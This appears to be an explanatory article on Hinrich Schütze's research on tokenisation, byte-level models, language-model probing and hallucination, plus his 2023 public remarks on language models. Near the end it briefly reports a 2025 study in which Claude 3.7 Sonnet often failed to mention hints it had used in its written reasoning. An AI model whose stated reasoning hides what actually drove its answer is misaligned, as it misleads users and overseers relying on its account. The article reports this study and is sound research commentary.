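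In the project's objective, published by CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, Schütze describes a problem broader than missing letters. He argues that rules for dividing text are arbitrary and error-prone, and that a system that treats each resulting piece as a separate symbol starts learning with those errors already in its input. The errors do the least damage in English news text and more in languages such as Czech, where a word takes many forms, and in social media posts full of misspellings. Schütze proposed a "non-symbolic" representation that would capture both the form and the meaning of text without first dividing it into symbols.

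The objective doesn't specify a method, but Schütze had published one earlier in 2017, in *Nonsymbolic Text Representation*. He repeatedly cut the training text at random places and computed vectors for the resulting strings of characters. To represent a position in a new text, he added up the vectors of the strings that cover it. The "h" in "München", for example, belongs to "nch", "che", "hen" and many longer strings, so the result doesn't depend on any single division of the word being right. Word Space had used overlapping fourgrams in a similar way 25 years earlier. In 2017 he also co-organised the first workshop on subword and character-level models and a seminar on the same theme at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

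### What the project delivered

The grant paid for a great deal of research. LMU Munich's publication archive files 77 items under it, and the final report, CORDIS's *Non-sequence models for tokenization replacement*, highlights five results:

- word vectors for 1,259 languages in a single shared space
- Glot500, a language model covering hundreds of languages with little digital text
- a way to compute vectors for rare words from both their spelling and their contexts
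- a model of which prefixes and suffixes fit which English words
- a method for getting a model to do a task by describing it in text

In the report, the project team call the last one arguably the first work on prompt engineering. Its first version came out in January 2020, several months before GPT-3 made the idea famous. But in 2019 OpenAI researchers had already got GPT-2 to summarise articles by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of them, so "one of the first" would be safer.

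None of the five replaces tokenisation. The work on rare words and word formation fixes some of the problems tokenisation causes, while Glot500 relies on tokenisation, since the team added roughly 150,000 new word pieces to an existing model's vocabulary. That was a sensible way to reach more languages quickly, but it is the opposite of what the grant set out to do.

Some smaller papers from the project did study tokenisers directly, several of them by Hofmann, the linguist Janet Pierrehumbert and Schütze. *Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (2021) describes how the tokeniser of BERT, a Google language model, splits "superbizarre" into "superb", "iza" and "rre", which wrongly suggests that the word means something excellent. When the three researchers split words into meaningful parts, such as "super" and "bizarre", BERT classified them more accurately. In a 2022 paper they improved existing tokenisers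 by making them look for the longest known pieces in a word, which more often preserves its meaningful parts. Both methods improve how text is divided into symbols but still rely on that division.

The broader prediction has proved less accurate. In the objective, Schütze described language processing as severely limited compared with humans and treated tokenisation as a main reason. Language models have since improved enormously, in many languages and on messy text, while still using word pieces as input. More data and larger models overcame many of the limits he had attributed to the tokeniser. The remaining problems are narrower: weak spelling, higher costs for some languages, and trouble with data such as computer code and DNA, where single characters matter.

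### The 2026 *Nature* paper

Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues reported in *Bolmo* (2025) that all leading models still used word pieces in December 2025. They suggested that this was because researchers had mostly trained byte-reading models from scratch and could not match the money and effort going into ordinary models. Minixhofer's team instead converted an existing model to read bytes.

They kept its large central network and replaced the tokeniser with small modules. One module reads the bytes, and another groups them into short patches for the central network to process. A last module turns the output back into bytes. In the first stage of training, they froze the central network and taught the new modules to imitate the original model. In the second, they trained everything together. This training took less than 1% of the text normally used for such a model.

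A tokeniser's boundaries depend on the text that follows. For example, it cuts "Wor!" after the "r" but keeps "World" whole. Earlier byte models had to place each boundary without access to later bytes, so they could not reproduce these boundaries. Minixhofer and colleagues gave the module access to the next byte when it reads a prompt, and it then matched more than 99% of the original boundaries.

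The table compares their model, Bolmo 7B, with Olmo 3 7B, the ordinary model they converted. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and editing characters in English | 56.9 | 78.6 |
| Science questions, multiple choice | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Programming, correct at first try | 49.0 | 40.6 |
| Programming, correct within 16 tries | 71.1 | 74.7 |

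Bolmo is far better with characters and somewhat worse at mathematics. Part of the gain on characters comes from 75 million tokens of training text that resembled the test. But Bolmo still did better than a version of Olmo 3 trained further on the same text, so reading bytes does seem to help.

*Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*. The published study also converts Qwen3 and Llama 3, according to 何 (2026) in *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進*, an article for a Taiwanese news site. The largest models tested have about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

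Schütze is not an author, but he and Pierrehumbert jointly advised the last author, Hofmann, when Hofmann was a doctoral student at Oxford and a researcher at LMU. CORDIS lists at least eleven papers by Hofmann and Schütze among the project's publications. Hofmann then worked at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington before returning to LMU as a junior professor, as MCML (2026) announced in April. It is fair to say that he learned about the problem in Schütze's project, but he and his co-authors solved this part of it elsewhere, after the grant had ended.

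Their solution also differs from the one Schütze had in mind. Bolmo takes bytes as input, but it groups them into patches after learning to copy a tokeniser's boundaries, and it keeps the original model's vectors for word pieces. The model now divides the text itself, and further training can change how it does so. Bytes are also not neutral between languages, since most letters in English take one byte while a Chinese character usually takes three. Minixhofer and colleagues note that this inefficiency may persist.

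Models that learn their own boundaries come closer to what Schütze proposed. In October 2026, Cartesia reported in *From Tokens to Bytes I* that a model of this kind matched an open model with 3 billion parameters while using a tenth of the data and computation. If such results hold for the largest models, Schütze will have been right about the direction the field should take, though too pessimistic about how much progress it could make otherwise.

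### Offices and honours

Schütze was general chair of the ACL's 2013 conference in Bulgaria, the field's main annual meeting. In 2020 he was the society's president, an office filled by a vote of the members. Since 2016 he has also been an action editor of its journal, *Transactions of the ACL*, choosing reviewers for submitted papers and deciding which papers to accept.

ACL named him a fellow in 2022, citing his work on representing language with statistics and neural networks "below, beyond and above the word level". His fourgrams and later work on tokenisation are below the word level, and the context vectors he used to separate word senses are above it. ACL gave him its Test-of-Time Award in 2023.

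Schütze is a fellow of ELLIS, a network of European machine learning researchers. Academia Europaea dates the fellowship to 2020, while the group's own page gives 2021. In 2022 he became a fellow of hessian.AI, the AI centre of the German state of Hesse. Academia Europaea also lists a 2016 Opus Magnum award from the Volkswagen Foundation, which frees professors from teaching so that they can write a major book. The academy elected him to its informatics section in 2026.

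### His present post

Sources differ slightly on whether he still holds the Munich chair. Academia Europaea's profile, last changed on 20 May 2026, dates it "2013 - 2026", while the longer curriculum vitae on the same site, changed a week earlier, has "since 2013". In September 2026, LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Hinrich Schütze* still listed him as holder of the chair and co-director of CIS. Web and news searches found no announcement of a retirement or a successor.

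He is still publishing. MCML's *Research Group Valentin Hofmann* lists a paper by Schütze, Hofmann and four colleagues on a collection of queer slang, for the NeurIPS machine learning conference that opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026.

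## What has his group found about language models, and what does he say about them in public?

Much of the Munich group's work is on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or next words. Schütze and his students have often studied them by probing, which means giving a trained model specially designed inputs and checking what it predicts.

### Negation and distraction

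In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues reported that language models could recall facts if a question was turned into a sentence with a gap. For example, "Who wrote 'Dubliners'?" became "___ wrote 'Dubliners'", and the model had to fill in the name. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Schütze and Nora Kassner, one of his doctoral students, changed such sentences slightly to test whether the models had really learned the facts. The paper appeared at the ACL's 2020 conference.

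The first change was to add a "not". Google's BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave that answer a slightly higher probability in the second sentence. On the largest set of facts, about 20,000 from the database Wikidata, the larger of two BERT versions gave the same first answer to a statement and its negation 45% of the time. For one version of ELMo, an older model, the figure was 89%.

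The second change was to put a misleading word in front of the sentence. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT answered "talk". Kassner and Schütze used only sentences that BERT had previously completed correctly, so any mistake came from the added word. The table gives the results for the largest group, 7,034 facts, with a sentence about Munich as the example.

| Added before "Munich is located in ___" | Example | Correct answers lost (%) |
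|---|---|---|
| A random word | Dinosaurs? | 22 |
| The right answer to a similar question | Somalia? | 48 |
| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | Prussia? | 60 |
| The same, then 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? … "Good to know." | 41 |

They suspected that BERT was mostly matching the sentence to similar ones in its training text, where negated statements are rare. To test this, they trained a new BERT on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative statements, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It memorised about 90% of the statements it had read but got only about 20% of new ones right. When they trained it on statements labelled true or false, it classified every new one correctly, which showed that BERT could learn negation but had not learned it from filling in missing words.

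Kassner and Schütze thought that language models would probably need new architectures to handle such sharp distinctions. They were wrong about simple negation. Current chat models easily handle a sentence like "Birds cannot fly", and most are still transformers, the type of neural network BERT uses. Their call for better ways to assess a model's confidence has held up better. BERT had to fill every gap, and its probabilities did not reliably separate informed guesses from random ones. Schütze returned to the subject in 2023.

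### A small model that rivalled GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 attracted attention because it could do a new task when given a few examples in its prompt. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and few universities could have run it. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) got similar results from a model with 223 million parameters.

Their method, pattern-exploiting training or PET, turns each task into a sentence with a gap. To classify a restaurant review, for example, the program adds "It was ___" to the end. "Great" stands for a positive review and "terrible" for a negative one, and the model's raw scores s for the two words give the probability:

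P(positive) = e^s(great) / (e^s(great) + e^s(terrible))

If the scores are 3 and 1, the probability is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. Training on a few labelled examples then adjusts the model to make the right word more likely. This needs fewer examples than ordinary training because the added words already give the model some information about the task.

Some wordings work much better than others, and with only 32 examples it is hard to tell which. Schick and Schütze therefore used several wordings, trained three models for each, and combined the models' predictions to label up to 20,000 unlabelled examples. They then trained a final model on these labels. A variant called iPET repeats the labelling in several rounds, with more examples each time. Tokenisation caused a problem here too, because the original method required every answer to be a single token and failed if the tokeniser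 cut "terrible" into "terri" and "ble". The 2020 paper extended the method to longer answers.

They tested it on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks that was then considered difficult.

| Model | Parameters | Labelled examples per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 32, in the prompt | 71.8 |
| PET | 223 million | 32, for training | 74.0 |
| iPET | 223 million | 32, for training | 75.4 |
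| Best model at the time | 11 billion | the full training sets | 89.3 |

One of the eight tasks was to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the problem Schütze had worked on at Xerox PARC. GPT-3 got 49.4% right and PET 50.7%, no better than chance. The best model trained on all the data reached 76.9%.

The comparison with GPT-3 isn't quite like for like. PET used unlabelled examples that GPT-3 did not have, although Schick and Schütze reported similar performance without them. PET also had to be trained for each task, for several hours on one graphics processor, while GPT-3 needed no further training. That convenience mattered more in the end, and most people now use one large model and tell it in the prompt what to do. But Schick and Schütze were right that performance doesn't depend only on size, and open models with a few billion parameters now do better than the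 original GPT-3 on most tests.

### Long texts without matching words

Language models can now read hundreds of thousands of tokens at once. The usual test of this ability is to hide a sentence in a long text and ask about it. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Schütze's group and Adobe Research, pointed out that the question often shares words with the hidden sentence, so a model can find the sentence just by looking for those words.

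They removed the shared words. In one example, the hidden sentence says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to connect the opera house with Dresden. The words "astronaut" and "cosmonaut" posed a similar difficulty in Schütze's early work.

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested scored half or less of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%. Modarressi and colleagues blamed the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words affect the next prediction. A long text contains many more words, and without a matching word there are few cues to which ones are relevant.

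The newest models they tested date from spring 2025, so the scores don't cover today's strongest models. Small models still had the problem in November 2026. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results on the same test for Qwen2.5-7B, whose score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. A method that uses the question to adjust how the model handles word positions raised these scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, which is still a drop of almost half.

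### Where a model keeps its facts

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* whether some of a model's neurons, the small units that each produce a number, deal with a relation such as "is the chief executive of", whichever company the question is about.

They studied two Llama-2 models from Meta and 12 relations. For each relation, they asked the model questions about it and four times as many about other relations, then ranked the neurons by how well their output separated the two groups. They switched off the top 3,000, about 0.4% of the neurons they considered in the smaller model, by setting their output to zero. Finally, they asked 50 new questions about the same relation with different people, companies or places.

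Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference, so the selected neurons are connected to the relation. But accuracy almost never fell to zero, and switching off more neurons made the model fail on more facts, which suggests that the model spreads its knowledge of a relation across many neurons.

These neurons are also less specific than the name "relation-specific" suggests. The sets for "father" and "mother" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, though the questions for these two relations also shared many of the same people. Switching off the neurons for constellations made the models worse at naming the continent of a landmark. In the smaller model, answers about people's mothers improved when Liu and colleagues switched off the neurons of certain other relations. The effects on other relations also differed between the two models,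 though both had learned from the same data. Such side effects make it hard to remove or correct one kind of knowledge alone.

### Why some questions invite invented answers

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why models hallucinate, or make up answers. They asked models about people, companies, stars and buildings with invented names. The right response is "I don't know", but when asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in, a model answered "United States".

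They suspected that this happens more with some relations because of the way models represent them. Inside a model, a landmark and its country each have a vector. For some relations, a single formula turns the first vector into something close to the second, whichever landmark it is:

ô = W s + b

Here s is the vector of the subject (the landmark), and ô is the formula's guess at the vector of the object (the country). W is a table of numbers and b a fixed shift, and Lu and colleagues estimated both from known facts. They then measured on other facts how much closer the formula gets to the true vector o than the subject's own vector:

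Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine is the similarity measure also used in Word Space. A high Δcos means the relation is nearly linear. Δcos was 0.94 for the country of a landmark but only 0.62 for the chief executive of a company. If the formula works for any landmark, it also produces a plausible country for one that doesn't exist, so the model can answer when it should refuse.

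The results fit this idea. Across 15 relations, with 200 questions each, models invented answers more often when the relation was more linear. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 in the four main models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and was 0.58 in a model with 123 billion. When models gave wrong answers about real people and things, those answers were also more often of the right type, such as an actual country, for linear relations.

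This doesn't prove that linearity causes the inventions. There are far fewer countries than possible chief executives, so a country is easier to guess anyway. Lu and colleagues checked for this and still found an effect of linearity, but acknowledged that they could not fully separate the two effects. To do so, they would have to change the vectors inside a model and see whether its answers change.

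The group also continues to work on languages with little digital text. MCML lists two projects from 2026: GlotWeb, an index of web pages in minority languages, and GlotOCR Bench, a test of how well programs read text in many scripts.

### The 2023 press briefing

Schütze's fullest public statements about language models come from a press briefing on 23 March 2023, nine days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Science Media Center Germany published the German transcript as *Sprachmodelle, Robotik, Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion* (2023). The other speakers were Nicole Krämer, a social psychologist at the University of Duisburg-Essen, and Marc Toussaint, a roboticist at the Technical University of Berlin.

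Schütze called language models a technological revolution comparable to the internet and the smartphone. He expected them to change how people write, program and learn. He also expected many jobs to disappear, especially those that consist of collecting and summarising information. He mentioned customer service and perhaps accounting, and said many people would need retraining. The comparison has held up well, but the forecast about jobs is harder to judge because he gave no numbers or dates.

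His main worry was misplaced trust. He expected people to be tempted to leave decisions in law, medicine, tax and investment to these models, which sound certain even when they are wrong. He said that people normally assume a very confident speaker has a reason for that confidence. The only exception he mentioned was fraudsters, who might sometimes be completely wrong despite sounding certain.

Krämer disagreed. She thought people are good at judging information, especially when it matters to them, and would quickly learn what to believe. She said news reports about ChatGPT's mistakes were already helping, and that many people distrust algorithms anyway. But she thought programs that seem human might win more trust than they deserve, and said people are bad at protecting their own data.

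Her argument answers only part of his. People may well learn that chatbots make mistakes, but they still can't tell which answer is wrong if all the answers sound equally sure. For that they need to check the source, and another danger Schütze saw was that chatbots make this harder. A search engine shows which website a statement comes from, so the reader can judge the organisation behind it and look at the context, but a chatbot's answer removes both. He knew that search companies were working on showing sources, but thought readers would have to do more work to get back the transparency they already had. AI search services now commonly put links next to their answers, but a reader still has to open them and compare.

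### Certainty, invention and explanation

Schütze named three basic problems with language models: they cannot judge their own certainty, they make things up, and they cannot explain how they reached a decision. He said that more data and larger models would not solve these problems and that researchers would need fundamentally different approaches.

His claim about certainty was too strong even for 2023. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had just shown that the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy before the final stages of training, and less closely afterwards. Lu and colleagues also cite evidence that models have internal mechanisms for detecting that they don't know something, and that these lead to many refusals. So a model has information about its own certainty, but its answers don't always reflect it. Schütze's group is still working on this,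 and MCML lists a January 2026 paper he co-wrote, *Calibration Is Not Enough*, about measuring confidence when the wording or language changes.

At the same briefing, he said developers had already improved control of the worst errors, including hallucinations, by orders of magnitude. The experiments with invented names show that hallucinations persisted in 2026, at least in small open models.

Schütze's criticism that language models don't explain their answers still largely holds, although this is where they appear to have changed the most. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may not match the process that produced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into test questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it. Newer models may do better or worse. Researchers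 can also look for explanations inside the model, but these can be untidy, as the results on relation neurons show.

### Scale, the transformer and "real AI"

When asked which new approaches he had in mind, Schütze said there was no clear solution. He suggested models whose inner workings are partly symbolic, so that people can understand them, and models that also learn from images and other contact with the physical world.

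Progress since then partly supports him. Models got larger, but developers also introduced new training methods, such as rewarding a model for correct answers to problems that a program can check. In mathematics, some systems combine a neural network that writes proofs with a symbolic program that verifies them step by step. But the model that writes the proofs is still entirely neural, so this is a smaller break than he thought necessary.

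He also doubted that the transformer would remain the basic architecture for the next 10, 20 or 30 years. He said it makes no assumptions about its data and lets everything connect with everything, whereas a newborn's brain already has a structure. This is compatible with his thesis, which argued against innate knowledge of syntax, because a brain can have a structure at birth without containing any grammar. Less than four years have passed, so it is too early to judge the prediction. Many large models now send each token through only a few of their specialised parts, which is a small step in the direction he described.

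Finally, he said that nobody had yet achieved real artificial intelligence, by which he meant the ability to draw conclusions, understand the physical and social world deeply, and learn mathematics. He said the models could do none of this and that the work would take decades, if not longer. He soon turned out to be wrong about mathematics. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which also takes a great deal of reasoning. It is harder to test how deeply models understand the physical and social world, and these proofs don't answer that question.

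These results also count against his view of language models. He called them "similarity models", which do brilliantly when their training text contains enough similar cases to adapt. The description fits BERT's mistakes with birds and his own word vectors. But the training text contains no proof of an open theorem, so a model that finds one must at least be combining what it has read in ways that similarity alone doesn't explain. He had a similar view of creativity, which he compared to photography because if a model writes 20 texts, one is probably quite good, but a person has to pick it out.

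When a journalist asked why ChatGPT was bad at rhyming and counting syllables in German, Schütze blamed the smaller amount of German training data and expected the gap to close fairly soon. Surprisingly, he didn't mention tokenisation, which hides the letters of a word from the model and was the subject of his European grant at the time.

A limited news search found no later public statements by Schütze about language models, and none about AI regulation or the wider risks of AI. He didn't discuss regulation at the briefing either, so there is no basis for attributing a position on it to him.
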